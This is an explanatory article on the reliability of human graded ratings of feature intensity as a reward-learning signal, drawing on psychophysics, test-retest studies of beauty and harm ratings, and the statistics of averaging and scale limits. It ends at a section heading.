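# How reliable are human ratings of feature intensity as a training signal?

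## What a graded feature judgment is and how a learner uses it

A graded feature judgment is a person's report, on a scale, of how much of some property a thing has. For example, a diner might rate a soup's saltiness 7 out of 10, or a moderator might mark a message as "moderately harmful". Psychologists have long studied such reports. Psychophysics examines how sensations grow with the physical quantities behind them, and psychometrics examines how well a set of answers measures what its designers want to measure. Machine learning researchers now also use such reports to teach a robot or a language model what people want, in a field called reward learning.

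Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. A person looks at one position of the arm and rates, from 0 to 10, how strongly the statement "the cup is too near the laptop" holds. She answers 7. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) used this scene in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* to study how people can teach a robot one aspect of a task at a time.

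The *state*, s, is whatever the person judges. Here it is a configuration of the robot and its surroundings, but it can also be an image, a text or a stretch of behaviour. In the simulated kitchen in *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), a state is a list of 23 numbers: the position and orientation of the robot's gripper, the positions of a laptop, a stove and a person, and two further quantities such as the heat of the stove and the fullness of the cup. A *feature* is a property that a state can have to a greater or lesser degree. The *feature function*, φ(s), gives the amount of the feature in each state, and the learner tries to recover this function. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) defined the laptop feature by horizontal distance within a radius of 0.3 metres, so a cup carried high above the laptop counts as near it.

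Features matter because rewards are built out of them. In the simplest and still common form, the reward of a state is a weighted sum,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

and the reward of a whole movement is the total over the states it passes through. The weights express how much each feature matters to the person; nearness to the laptop gets a negative one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps this form, with features that engineers write by hand, that a system learns from data, or that a language model proposes. A *reward model* is a learned function that scores states or behaviour in this way or in a more complicated one. Developers then train a policy, the rule by which the robot picks its actions, to collect as high a score as possible. A mistake in φ therefore ends up in behaviour, and the training favours states that the reward model overrates.

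### From the number to the reward

The most direct use of the 7 is regression. The learner treats each label y as the true amount plus an error,

y = φ(s) + ε,

and looks for the function φ̂ that makes the sum of the squared differences between φ̂(s) and y as small as possible. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion*, did this with the emotional tone of a robot's movements. Twelve people each labelled 40 trajectories (recorded or planned movements) of a simulated vacuum robot for valence, arousal and dominance: roughly, how pleasant, how excited and how much in control the robot seemed. The researchers fitted a neural network to the labels by squared error. They then had the robot move in the style of six named emotions, and the participants recognised the intended emotion more often than chance would allow.

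Given enough data, a squared-error fit converges to the average label for each state. It recovers φ only where that average equals φ(s). The usual way of pooling and weighting the labels also relies on four assumptions.

- *Equal steps.* The move from 2 to 3 stands for the same increase in nearness as the move from 8 to 9.
- *Constant noise.* Labels scatter equally at every level of the feature. If they do not, the fit can still be right on average, but it gives the shaky labels as much weight as the firm ones.
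- *No dependence on other items.* The 7 would have been a 7 whatever positions the person saw before it or alongside it.
- *Interchangeable raters.* Another person looking at the same cup would give the same number, apart from random error.

Rating noise is probably not constant across the scale, because a label near the maximum of 10 can err far downward but hardly at all upward. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of prompts to AI systems from 0 to 100, and their ratings varied more for prompts of middling to high harm. That variation combines disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's own ratings, but both affect a learner that pools the ratings.

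All four assumptions concern what happens between the cup and the number, and it helps to separate the stages.

| Stage | In the cup example |
|---|---|
| State | The arm holds the cup a certain distance from the laptop |
| Perceived magnitude | The rater's internal impression of how near that is |
| Response function | The rule by which she turns the impression into a point on the scale |
| Number | 7 |
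| Observation model | The learner's assumption about how a true amount produces a label; in plain regression, φ(s) + ε |
| Learned reward | The weighted sum, with the estimate φ̂ in the place of φ |

Plain regression models perception and response together as a linear function of feature intensity plus random noise. A rater whose response function is nonlinear, or whose standard shifts during the session, produces labels that fit this model badly even if she never makes a careless mistake.

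### What can be wrong with a rating, and what it can still carry

*Noise* is random variation, such as a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday for the same cup in the same place. *Bias* is a systematic shift. The difference matters in practice because only noise yields to more data of the same kind. If single ratings scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ and the mean itself sits b points away from the truth, the expected squared error of an average of n independent ratings is

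b² + σ²/n.

With a noise standard deviation of σ = 1.5 and a bias of b = 1, a single rating has an expected squared error of 3.25, and the average of nine ratings has 1.25. Averaging a thousand ratings would still leave an expected squared error of about 1, nearly all of it from the bias.

Some biases do little harm. If every label is one point too high, the learner still correctly ranks routes with the same number of steps. But a longer route collects the extra point more often, so the robot learns to favor shorter routes more than it should. A bias that affects only some states is worse, because it changes which places look dangerous.

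*Reliability* is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between states. If those differences contribute a variance of 6.75 and error contributes 2.25, reliability is 6.75/9, or 0.75. If the same rater sees only cups at similar distances, so that the real variance falls to 2.25, reliability drops to 0.5 even though she is just as careful. Reliability therefore depends on both the rater and the set of states she rates.

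Ratings can be highly reliable without being *valid*, that is, without measuring the intended feature. The laptop feature counts only horizontal distance, but a person who sees the cup half a metre above the keyboard may judge it far away and answer 2 every time. She is rating straight-line distance, and a robot that learns from her will carry coffee high over the laptop.

A learner can trust a rating only for its *ordinal* information, meaning which of two states has more of the feature, or also for its *interval* information, meaning how large the differences are. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people from language models, four raters scored prompts for harmfulness. Their median scores ran from 2 to 4, yet they put the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The absolute level of harm therefore depended on the rater, but the ranking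 of categories barely did. Averaging over many prompts removes much of the noise from the category rankings. On the severity of single prompts, the same raters agreed only moderately, with coefficients between 0.43 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

A reward that adds up features over time needs ratings that do more than put states in the right order. Suppose a robot must choose between two routes of two steps each, and the better route is the one with the smaller total nearness. The first passes through states with true nearness 5 and 5, for a total of 10, and the second through states with 1 and 8, for a total of 9, so the robot should take the second. Suppose a rater calls the 1 a 1, the 5 a 4 and the 8 a 9. She has put every state in the right order, but her ratings total 8 for the first route and 10 for the second, so the robot takes the first.

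Common tests of reward models can miss such errors. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of models that score a robot's progress on a task, points out that benchmarks in which a model picks the best of several attempts mainly test comparative judgment. A model can do well on these benchmarks even when its score has no absolute meaning.

### "How close?" and "how good?"

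A person can rate a single feature, such as how near the cup is to the laptop, or how good the robot's behaviour is overall. Rating overall behaviour requires her to weigh nearness against speed, the tilt of the cup and whatever else she cares about, and the learner cannot infer from a low rating which of these displeased her. Bobu and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in demonstrations. A person who steers the cup around the laptop may want to protect the laptop, but a robot could just as well infer that she likes curved paths. They therefore propose teaching features separately.

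When two people disagree about how far a cup is from a laptop, at least one of them is wrong or they understood the question differently, but both may be reporting their preferences accurately when they disagree about how good a movement is.

The two are not always easy to separate, as the running example shows. "Near" describes a distance, but "too near" also applies a standard, which can depend on what is in the cup. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues build their method on this observation. They distinguish the plain feature (distance) from a "calibrated" one that also takes account of context, so that a full cup close to the laptop counts for more than an empty one at the same distance. They teach the calibrated feature by showing people two states and asking in which one the robot better respects the feature, rather than by asking for ratings. In their study of twelve users, six wanted broadly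 the same relation between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, and the other six described five variations on it. The sample is small, but it suggests that people disagree once a feature question includes a judgment of importance.

Verbosity is a fairly descriptive feature, while harmfulness is far more evaluative, though still only one aspect of an answer. Much of the research on human ratings in reward learning concerns overall goodness, and its findings apply unevenly to ratings of features. Effects of using a numerical scale should appear in both kinds of rating, but effects of weighing one value against another are less likely when a person rates a descriptive feature such as distance.

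### Are people "notoriously unreliable"?

Bobu and colleagues rejected the plain regression set out above. They argued that asking people to label states with feature values would take too many labels, and that the fit might be arbitrarily noisy because people are "notoriously unreliable at quantifying their preferences with any degree of precision". They instead used feature traces, in which a person leads the arm from a state with much of the feature to one with little.

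The quotation refers to "preferences", and for support the researchers cite Darius Braziunas and Craig Boutilier (2008), who write about eliciting utilities. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, so it falls on the goodness side of the distinction. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), also describes utility functions as "very difficult for users to assess", with shopping sites and clinical decisions among its applications. In such problems, the attributes of an outcome are usually known. A patient can understand that one treatment brings three days of nausea and another ten, but she finds it hard to put a number on how much those seven extra days matter against a better chance of recovery.

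The cited source is therefore not about features in the relevant sense, and it does not estimate how noisily people judge the distance between a cup and a laptop. The experiments with feature traces do not provide this estimate either, because they compare traces with learning a reward from whole demonstrations, not with regression on ratings.

In practice, the same researchers are also less strict than the sentence implies. In the 2022 version, a person whose trace starts or ends partway along the feature's range can give the level there as a percentage from 0 to 100. In the 2021 version the person gives a rating from 0 to 10, and one of the six features, which penalised passing between two objects, needed some traces with such labels. Bobu and her co-author Anca Dragan also took part in the study of emotional movement, which fitted a network to direct numerical labels and got usable results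 from 40 labels per person. That result suggests that graded feature labels are not worthless, but it does not settle the matter, because the people who judged the finished movements had also supplied the labels, and recognition above chance is a weak test. The claim is best read as a reasonable worry borrowed from research on utilities, and the reliability of graded labels has to be measured separately for features.

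### Graded labels in 2025 and 2026

Robot learning uses graded labels mostly for whole trajectories. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Waymo asked trained raters to score possible five-second continuations of difficult traffic scenes from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and they may deduct more when faults combine. The result is a rating of goodness built from features, and the people who wrote the instructions set most of the weights in advance.

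A driving model then receives the full score of a rated trajectory if its own path stays close to the rated one, and a fraction of the score if it strays. At 1.3 times the permitted distance, a score of 10 falls to about 5. Poutine, a model entered in the company's 2025 challenge, used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Multiplying a rating by a fraction requires even more than interval information, because half of 10 is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero.

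Other researchers assume less about what the number means. In rating-based reinforcement learning, a person sorts trajectories into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use only the order of these classes in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) treats each rating as both a category and a quantity, and lets the system learn how much weight to give each interpretation.

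For text, developers collect ratings of single attributes, such as helpfulness or verbosity, and of harm. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses more than 82,000 harm ratings of model outputs, made on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" by 17 annotators in its first phase and 12 in its second. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains classifiers to recognise harmful prompts, collected ratings on a four-point scale and reduced them to two categories for training. When its annotators disagreed, their ratings typically differed by one category, and seldom did one annotator rate a prompt safe and another rate it harmful. Reducing the scale to two categories removes much of that disagreement, but it also removes the distinction between mildly and severely harmful prompts.

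Researchers also use human judgments to check automated graders. *RoboReward* (2026) presents a model that scores a robot's progress from video on a scale from 1 (no change towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). To build a trustworthy test set of 2,831 examples, one person reviewed each proposed score and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer saw the score and a language model's reasons for it before deciding, so an acceptance is weaker evidence than a matching independent rating. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used the same grader and rescaled the five points to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, the step from "no success" to "minimal progress" adds as much reward as the step from "near completion" to "perfect completion", although the wording of the scale doesn't imply that the two steps are equal.

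## How much the same person's rating varies on repetition

The most direct way to measure a rater's noise is to show her the same state twice and compare the two ratings. People who collect labels for language technology hardly ever do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers. Of more than 80,000 papers, only 56 report how well annotators agreed with themselves. Papers usually report agreement between annotators instead, which mixes each person's noise with lasting differences between people. Much of the best evidence on repetition therefore comes from psychology, starting with simple sensations such as loudness and size.

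### Telling two stimuli apart and naming one

Perception is noisy even before anyone chooses a number. A person who lifts two nearly equal weights will pick out the heavier one on some trials and miss it on others. The *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest difference that she detects on most trials, by one common convention three quarters of them. According to *Weber's law*, it is roughly a constant fraction of the starting amount,

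ΔI = kI,

where I is the intensity and k depends on the sense. Suppose k is 0.05 for distance. A person then notices a shift of half a centimetre when the cup is 10 centimetres from the laptop, but at 40 centimetres the cup has to move by 2. The error in her impression grows in the same way, so sensory noise alone already conflicts with the assumption that labels scatter equally at every level of the feature.

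Even so, her eyes can distinguish more steps than a ten-point scale has. With k at 0.05, there are about 28 just-noticeable steps between 10 and 40 centimetres, but nobody could look at a single distance and say reliably which of the 28 it was. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews experiments on this problem, such as ones in which a person hears one tone from a set and has to give its number. People do far worse than their ability to tell pairs apart would suggest. In one experiment, participants almost never confused two neighbouring stimuli presented on their own, but were considerably less accurate on the same two within a larger set. Spacing a set of tones more widely, over 363–652 hertz instead of 420–563 hertz, hardly improved identification, so the ear's resolution is not what limits people.

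Researchers express the limit in *bits*, which measure how much information a person's answer gives about the stimulus. Naming two equally likely stimuli without error conveys one bit, four stimuli two bits, and eight stimuli three, so *n* bits correspond to 2ⁿ levels named without error. As experimenters add stimuli to a set, the information rises until it reaches a ceiling. Stewart and colleagues collected these ceilings from several decades of work. The table shows a selection, with the bits converted to levels.

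| What people identified | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of an odour | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness or sweetness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9–2.2 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Pitch of a tone | 1.6–2.3 | 3.0–4.9 |
| Length of a line | 2.4–3.0 | 5.3–8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1–3.5 | 8.6–11.3 |
| Point that divides a scale | 3.2–3.9 | 9.2–14.9 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8–4.5 | 7.0–22.6 |

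A scale from 0 to 10 has 11 answers, or about 3.5 bits, and a scale from 0 to 100 has almost 6.7 bits. People leave most of that resolution unused when they judge smells, tastes and sounds. They do better with angles and points on a scale, probably because they can compare them with the horizontal, the vertical or the ends of the scale. The cup and the laptop resemble these cases, since the laptop is in view. Someone rating how verbose or harmful a text is has no such reference.

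In all these tasks, people name the smallest and largest stimuli more accurately than those in the middle. Much of this advantage arises because people can mistake the quietest tone in a set only for a louder one, but can mistake a middle tone for its neighbour on either side. When researchers corrected for this, most of the advantage disappeared. Some of it seems to be real, because people still confuse neighbouring tones most in the middle of the range on a measure that allows for the restricted choice of answers. Stewart and colleagues explain both the ceiling and the pattern at the ends with a model in which people judge each stimulus against the one just before it.

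### Where repeated ratings change

Unlike identification tasks, most graded judgments have no right answer. *Certainty in Categorical Judgment of Size* (Fimbel, Michaud and Martin, 2009) measured only how consistent such judgments are. Twenty volunteers saw blue disks of 64 sizes, with each size shown about five times, and rated every disk with one of five letters from A (small) to E (large). On average, a volunteer gave the same letter every time for 45% of the sizes.

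The changes clustered around the borders between letters. A person consistently gave a C to disks in the middle of her "C" range but switched between C and D near its border with D. The same person gave three different letters for under 1% of the range of disks. There were only five presentations, and more could only have increased the share rated inconsistently.

The same volunteers had practised with three letters, and their answers in that task were inconsistent over only 27% of the range. Three letters have two borders and five letters have four, so the uncertain zone around each border was about equally wide in both tasks. A finer scale therefore requires more precise answers and also makes people change them more often. The results may also reflect Weber's law. Each of the letters for the two largest groups of disks had a steady zone of 6.7% of the range, compared with 11.7% for the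 others, and Fimbel and colleagues think the most likely reason is noise that grows with size.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how alike two language-model responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first. That is a good result, but one point is a quarter of the scale's range, so the ratings could still be fairly noisy. A continuous scale shows the size of the deviations better.

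### The same picture rated twice

In the first experiment of *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023), 50 people rated the beauty of 75 varied photographs on a slider from 1 to 7, and later rated them all again. The slider had no tick marks, and participants never saw the number recorded. The differences between first and second ratings had a standard deviation of 0.91. In the second experiment, 42 people judged how squashed each of 75 ellipses was, and the standard deviation of the differences was 0.97.

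A difference between two ratings contains the errors of both. If the errors ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and each has variance σ², then

Var(ε₁ − ε₂) = 2σ²,

and the standard deviation of a single rating is that of the difference divided by √2. This gives 0.64 for beauty and 0.69 for ellipses. The slider covers six units, so a typical error is about 11% of the scale. If noise stretches along with the scale, the rater who put the cup at 7 out of 10 has a standard deviation of a little over one point.

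People were thus no more consistent in rating a geometrical property with a correct answer than in rating beauty. Bobu and colleagues' remark that people are "notoriously unreliable" concerned preferences, but this comparison suggests it may also apply to descriptive features. However, the comparison involves only one feature of each sort, and a squashed circle is an unfamiliar thing to rate.

Ratings with an error of 11% can still be reliable. For beauty, the first ratings accounted for 81% of the variance in the second, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. If the two ratings are equally noisy, their correlation estimates reliability, so about 90% of the variance came from lasting differences in how people saw the photographs. These differences include personal taste, so the figure doesn't measure how much people agreed with one another. For ellipses, the first ratings explained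 only 22% of the variance, but the two percentages aren't comparable. The statistical model also gave each picture its own average, and these averages probably absorbed most of the real differences between ellipses because people see much the same shape in each one.

Reliability can be converted into bits for comparison with the identification experiments. If true amounts and errors are both normally distributed, a rating with reliability ρ carries −½ log₂(1 − ρ) bits about the true amount. A reliability of 0.9 gives 1.7 bits, or about three levels. The 2.2 bits for loudness correspond to a reliability of 0.95, so 95% of the variance in ratings may be real even when people can distinguish only five levels.

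### Discounting memory

Dividing by √2 assumes that the errors are independent. A person who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than her judgment is. To estimate this effect, Pombo and colleagues gave each picture a short name, such as John or Rose. In a separate round, participants saw only the names and rated the pictures from memory. Afterwards they chose which of three pictures belonged to each name, and the researchers analysed only the trials where they chose correctly.

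Ratings from memory were poor. For the photographs, they differed from the first ratings with a standard deviation of 2.37, which the researchers lowered to 2.23 to allow for lucky guesses in the naming test. They then assumed that a person who sees a picture again combines her memory with her fresh impression in the statistically best way, and gives each a weight equal to one over its variance. Under this rule the inverse variances add up, so

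1/σ_I² = 1/σ_R² − 1/σ_M²,

where σ_R is the deviation in the repeat round, σ_M the deviation from memory alone, and σ_I the deviation that would remain without memory. For the photographs this gives 1/0.91² − 1/2.23² = 1.01, and σ_I comes to 1.00 instead of 0.91. For the ellipses, 0.97 becomes 1.07. The error of a single rating then rises to about 0.71 and 0.76.

The correction is rough. The combination rule applies to the error of a single estimate, but the researchers used the deviations of differences between ratings, which also include the error of the first rating. A participant who wants to appear consistent may also rely on her memory more than the rule allows for, but with 75 pictures and such poor memory ratings, this is unlikely to have a large effect.

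Memory lowers the measured variation most when raters have few photographs to remember. In the seventh experiment, one group worked through the whole procedure with one photograph at a time, and another group with nine. The standard deviation of the difference between repeated ratings was 0.24 with one photograph and 0.64 with nine. Correcting for memory raised these figures to 0.52 and 0.73, so with one photograph the raw figure was less than half the corrected one. The corrected figure also increased with the size of the set, reaching 1.00 for the largest. But a larger set also means a longer wait before a photograph returns, and the experiment can't separate the effects of set size and waiting time.

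A developer who repeats an item after half a minute will overestimate the annotator's consistency. Very long gaps are also a problem because, as one practitioner interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* pointed out, an annotator's understanding of the property changes as she works through the data. If she rates an early item differently at the end of the week, the change may reflect learning rather than random noise.

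### Repeated ratings of text

Translation quality is closer to what language-model developers ask about than beauty or squashed circles are. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators to mark the errors in Japanese translations of English material and then score each translation from 0 to 100. Some translations appeared twice, and one person's two scores for the same translation differed by 5.5 to 14.1 points on average, depending on the group of translators and the screen layout. Scores from two different people differed by 13.4 to 20.0 points.

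If errors are normally distributed, the average gap between two scores for the same item is 1.13 times the standard deviation of a single score. That standard deviation was therefore about 5 to 12.5 points. The top of this range is close to the 11% of the scale found in the picture experiments, and the bottom is about half that. The translators could go back and change earlier scores, and they may well have recognised some of the duplicates, so their scores would perhaps have varied more otherwise.

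Harmfulness and overall liking are even more abstract. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such ratings often reflect no stable opinion. They studied two datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models on people's judgments. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbots' replies on a scale of about a hundred points. PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset included a planned retest, so the researchers used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were and looked for pairs of near-duplicates that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

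Ordinary noise would produce rates similar to these. If differences between repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 15 or 16 points out of 100, as they did for photographs and ellipses after rescaling, about a third of exact repetitions will be at least 15 points apart. The very large gaps in PluriHarms are more surprising. The same noise would put about 5% of pairs more than 30 points apart, but 16.7% of the prompt pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent had ratings that far apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

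The evidence from both datasets is weaker because people rated similar items rather than identical ones. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers considered four of these pairs to differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, for example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details the school keeps. The other three pairs supplied 281 observations, and in 29% of these the two ratings differed by more than 15 points. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably disagree.

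In PRISM the problem is more serious, because the search matched prompts but not replies. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the person may have preferred one reply to the other. A wider search with the same similarity threshold produced 43,933 pairs and an inconsistency rate of 54.9%, so the rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

When the researchers counted only pairs with the same model, prompt and reply, 44 true repetitions remained. Their scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers looked for repetitions only among pairs already known to differ by at least 15 points, and they do not report how many identical pairs received similar scores. The 44 cases therefore show that large differences occur, but can't be used to estimate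 how often.

Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion, and 14 to preferences that people construct on the spot. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. They classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes. This pattern is partly a result of their method, because they classified cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. It is still plausible that people answer erratically when a question gives them nothing to judge.

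### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that random noise pushes ratings in one direction more often than the other, so it matters more than noise that cancels out. They divided the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then calculated the ratio of this variance to that of random selections from the same person's ratings. People with ratios below the median, the more consistent raters, rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than people above it. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who decide by majority whether a prompt scores above 50. Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the decision on 18.6% of prompts.

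The label "inconsistent" is questionable, since nobody in this analysis rated anything twice. A theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who scores them 30 and 90 has a high variance within the theme, while one who gives everything 95 has almost none. Yet the first may be the better judge. Strict raters also have less room to vary because their scores cluster near the top of the scale. Some of the 13-point gap could therefore reflect how strict the raters are, not how stable their ratings are. A developer who discarded the "inconsistent" half might lose the people who distinguish degrees of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

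Age, education, politics, personality and other traits barely predicted the ratio. After allowing for these traits, the theme accounted for about half of the remaining variance and the person for little more than a tenth, so screening out a few bad raters in advance would achieve little. The differences between themes may partly reflect how varied the prompts in each theme are.

### What averaging removes

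Averaging n independent ratings also raises their reliability. For one rating it is ρ = T/(T + E), where T is the variance of the true differences and E that of the errors. Replacing E with E/n gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the average:

ρ_n = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A single rating of each photograph has a reliability of 0.9. A second rating would raise it to 1.8/1.9, or 0.95, which is hardly worth the effort. If a developer needs finer distinctions and shows pictures whose true beauty is only half as spread out, T falls to a quarter of its previous value and the reliability of a single rating falls to 0.69. Four ratings of each picture bring it back to 4 × 0.69 / (1 + 3 × 0.69), or 0.9, so halving the spread of the states requires four times as many labels for the same reliability.

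The formula overstates how much averaging reduces error if the errors are correlated. A person who half-remembers her earlier answers repeats part of the same error each time. If the errors of four ratings have a correlation of 0.3, their average keeps 48% of the error variance of one rating, compared with 25% if the errors were independent. Longer gaps between repetitions and more items in between help reduce the correlation.

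The two reactor prompts may be a real example of a bias that averaging does not remove. Ninety-one people rated both, and the average ratings were 79.6 and 64.7. Even if the difference between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average difference would be only about 3, so chance does not explain a gap of 15. Either the wording shifted people's ratings in the same direction, or people saw a real difference between the requests that the researchers did not. If the requests really are equivalent, a reward model trained on these averages would learn to rate one as more harmful than the other when they are equally harmful.

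### Why ratings vary less near the ends of the scale

Noise also depends on where a state falls on the scale. Any rating Y on a scale from L to H satisfies (Y − L)(H − Y) ≥ 0, because neither bracket can be negative. Taking the average of this product over many ratings with mean m gives

Var(Y) ≤ (m − L)(H − m).

On a scale from 0 to 10, the variance can be as high as 25 if the mean is 5, but no higher than 9 if the mean is 9. At a mean of exactly 10 it has to be zero, since every single rating must then be a 10. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics*, use this limit to describe how people rate the quality of calls, video and web services. In their formula the actual variance is a fixed share a of the maximum,

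Var(Y) = a(m − L)(H − m),

with a value of a between 0 and 1 that researchers estimate from the data. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances*, fitted the formula to 16 collections of speech, image and video ratings and found values from 0.145 to 0.255. With a at 0.2, ratings from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2.2 at a mean of 5 and 1.3 at a mean of 9.

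The formula is only approximate on scales with few points. If the average on a five-point scale is 1.1, some people must have answered 2 or more, so the variance cannot be below 0.09. When *a* is 0.2, the formula gives 0.078, which is impossible. Fifteen of the 16 collections had values of *a* low enough to cause this problem. Pieper and Voran replace the formula with a curve that is flatter in the middle and stays within the possible range.

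These fits describe how much different people's ratings of one clip vary. A single person's repeated ratings would have their own, probably smaller, value of a, but the same upper limit applies because it follows from the scale alone. The PluriHarms pairs are consistent with this. Two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6 out of 100, and only 5% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, which averaged close to 50, the share was 22%. For the reactor prompts, which averaged 80 and 65, it was 24%, partly because their averages differ.

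Ratings near the end of a scale can vary little and still be wrong on average. In an earlier paper, *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026), Pieper and Voran point out that average ratings can equal the true quality at the end of a scale only if the ratings there do not vary at all. Suppose that a cup's true nearness is 10, the top of the scale, and the rater's impression fluctuates around 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5. She has to report everything above 10 as 10. Her ratings then have a standard deviation of only 0.88, but they average 9.4, and repeating the judgment does not correct this error. A learner that weights labels by the inverse of their variance would give these ratings almost three times as much weight as ratings from the middle of the scale, where the same fluctuation leaves the average nearly correct.

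## Why equal steps on the scale are not equal steps in the feature

Ratings with no noise can still mislead a learner. Regression on raw labels assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in the feature, but a rater's scores may rise quickly at first and then level off as the feature increases. Collecting more ratings gives a more precise estimate of this curve but doesn't straighten it. Psychologists have argued since 1860 about the shape of such curves, and about how much of it comes from perception and how much from the way people use numbers.

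### Fechner's logarithm

Weber's law for just-noticeable differences, ΔI = kI, describes which differences people can detect, not how strong any sensation is. To derive the strength of a sensation from this law, Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount, c, to the sensation.

A small change dI contains dI/(kI) just-noticeable differences, so the sensation ψ grows by

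dψ = c · dI/(kI).

Adding up these changes from the weakest detectable intensity, I₀, where the sensation is zero, gives

ψ = (c/k) ln(I/I₀).

*Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) describes the argument as an integration of Weber's law. The mathematics involves only that integration, but the argument also makes a psychological assumption, that c is constant. If it is, equal ratios of intensity produce equal steps of sensation. For example, half of the roughly 28 just-noticeable steps between 10 and 40 centimetres fall below 20 and half above, so the moves from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 40 should look equally large, although the second is twice as long.

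Detection experiments cannot test this assumption on their own. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, point out that a person's sensitivity to a small change depends both on how much her internal response shifts and on how noisy it is. If μ(I) is the average response and σ(I) its standard deviation, then

sensitivity = μ′(I)/σ(I),

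where μ′ is the slope of μ. Weber's law requires this ratio to fall as 1/I. A logarithmic μ with constant noise has this property, and so does a μ that is simply proportional to I, provided that the noise is proportional to I as well. In fact, any steadily rising μ will fit if σ has the right shape. Someone with a perfectly linear impression of distance could thus produce the same detection data as someone with a logarithmic one.

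### Stevens's power law

In the 1950s the American psychologist S. S. Stevens popularised a more direct method, *magnitude estimation*, which uses a scale with no upper limit. The experimenter plays a tone, calls its loudness 10, and asks listeners to number other tones in proportion, so one that sounds twice as loud gets 20. In another version, people choose their own starting number.

When Stevens plotted the logarithm of the average response against the logarithm of the intensity, the points fell close to a straight line for most senses. A straight line on such a plot is a power function,

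ψ = aI^β,

and the slope of the line is the exponent β. Under this law equal ratios of intensity produce equal *ratios* of sensation, whereas under Fechner's they produce equal differences. The table gives some typical exponents and what they imply when the stimulus doubles.

| What people judged | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.3 times as strong |
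| Loudness (by sound pressure) | 0.67 | 1.6 times |
| Area of a square | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2 times |
| Sweetness of sucrose | 1.3 | 2.5 times |
| Heaviness of lifted weights | 1.45 | 2.7 times |
| Electric shock to the fingers | 3.5 | 11 times |

These exponents vary more than a table suggests. Marks (1974), in *On scales of sensation*, collected several decades of loudness experiments and found that the exponents varied by a factor of about two. The exponents of individuals tested under identical conditions differed by at least as much. The spread of the stimuli also affects the exponent.

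The psychologist Lester Krueger obtained an exponent of 0.83 from single judgments of numerosity, the number of items in a display. At that exponent, doubling the items raises the reported number by a factor of only about 1.8, even though numerosity should be an easy case because the right answer is itself a number.

### Why category ratings curve against magnitude estimates

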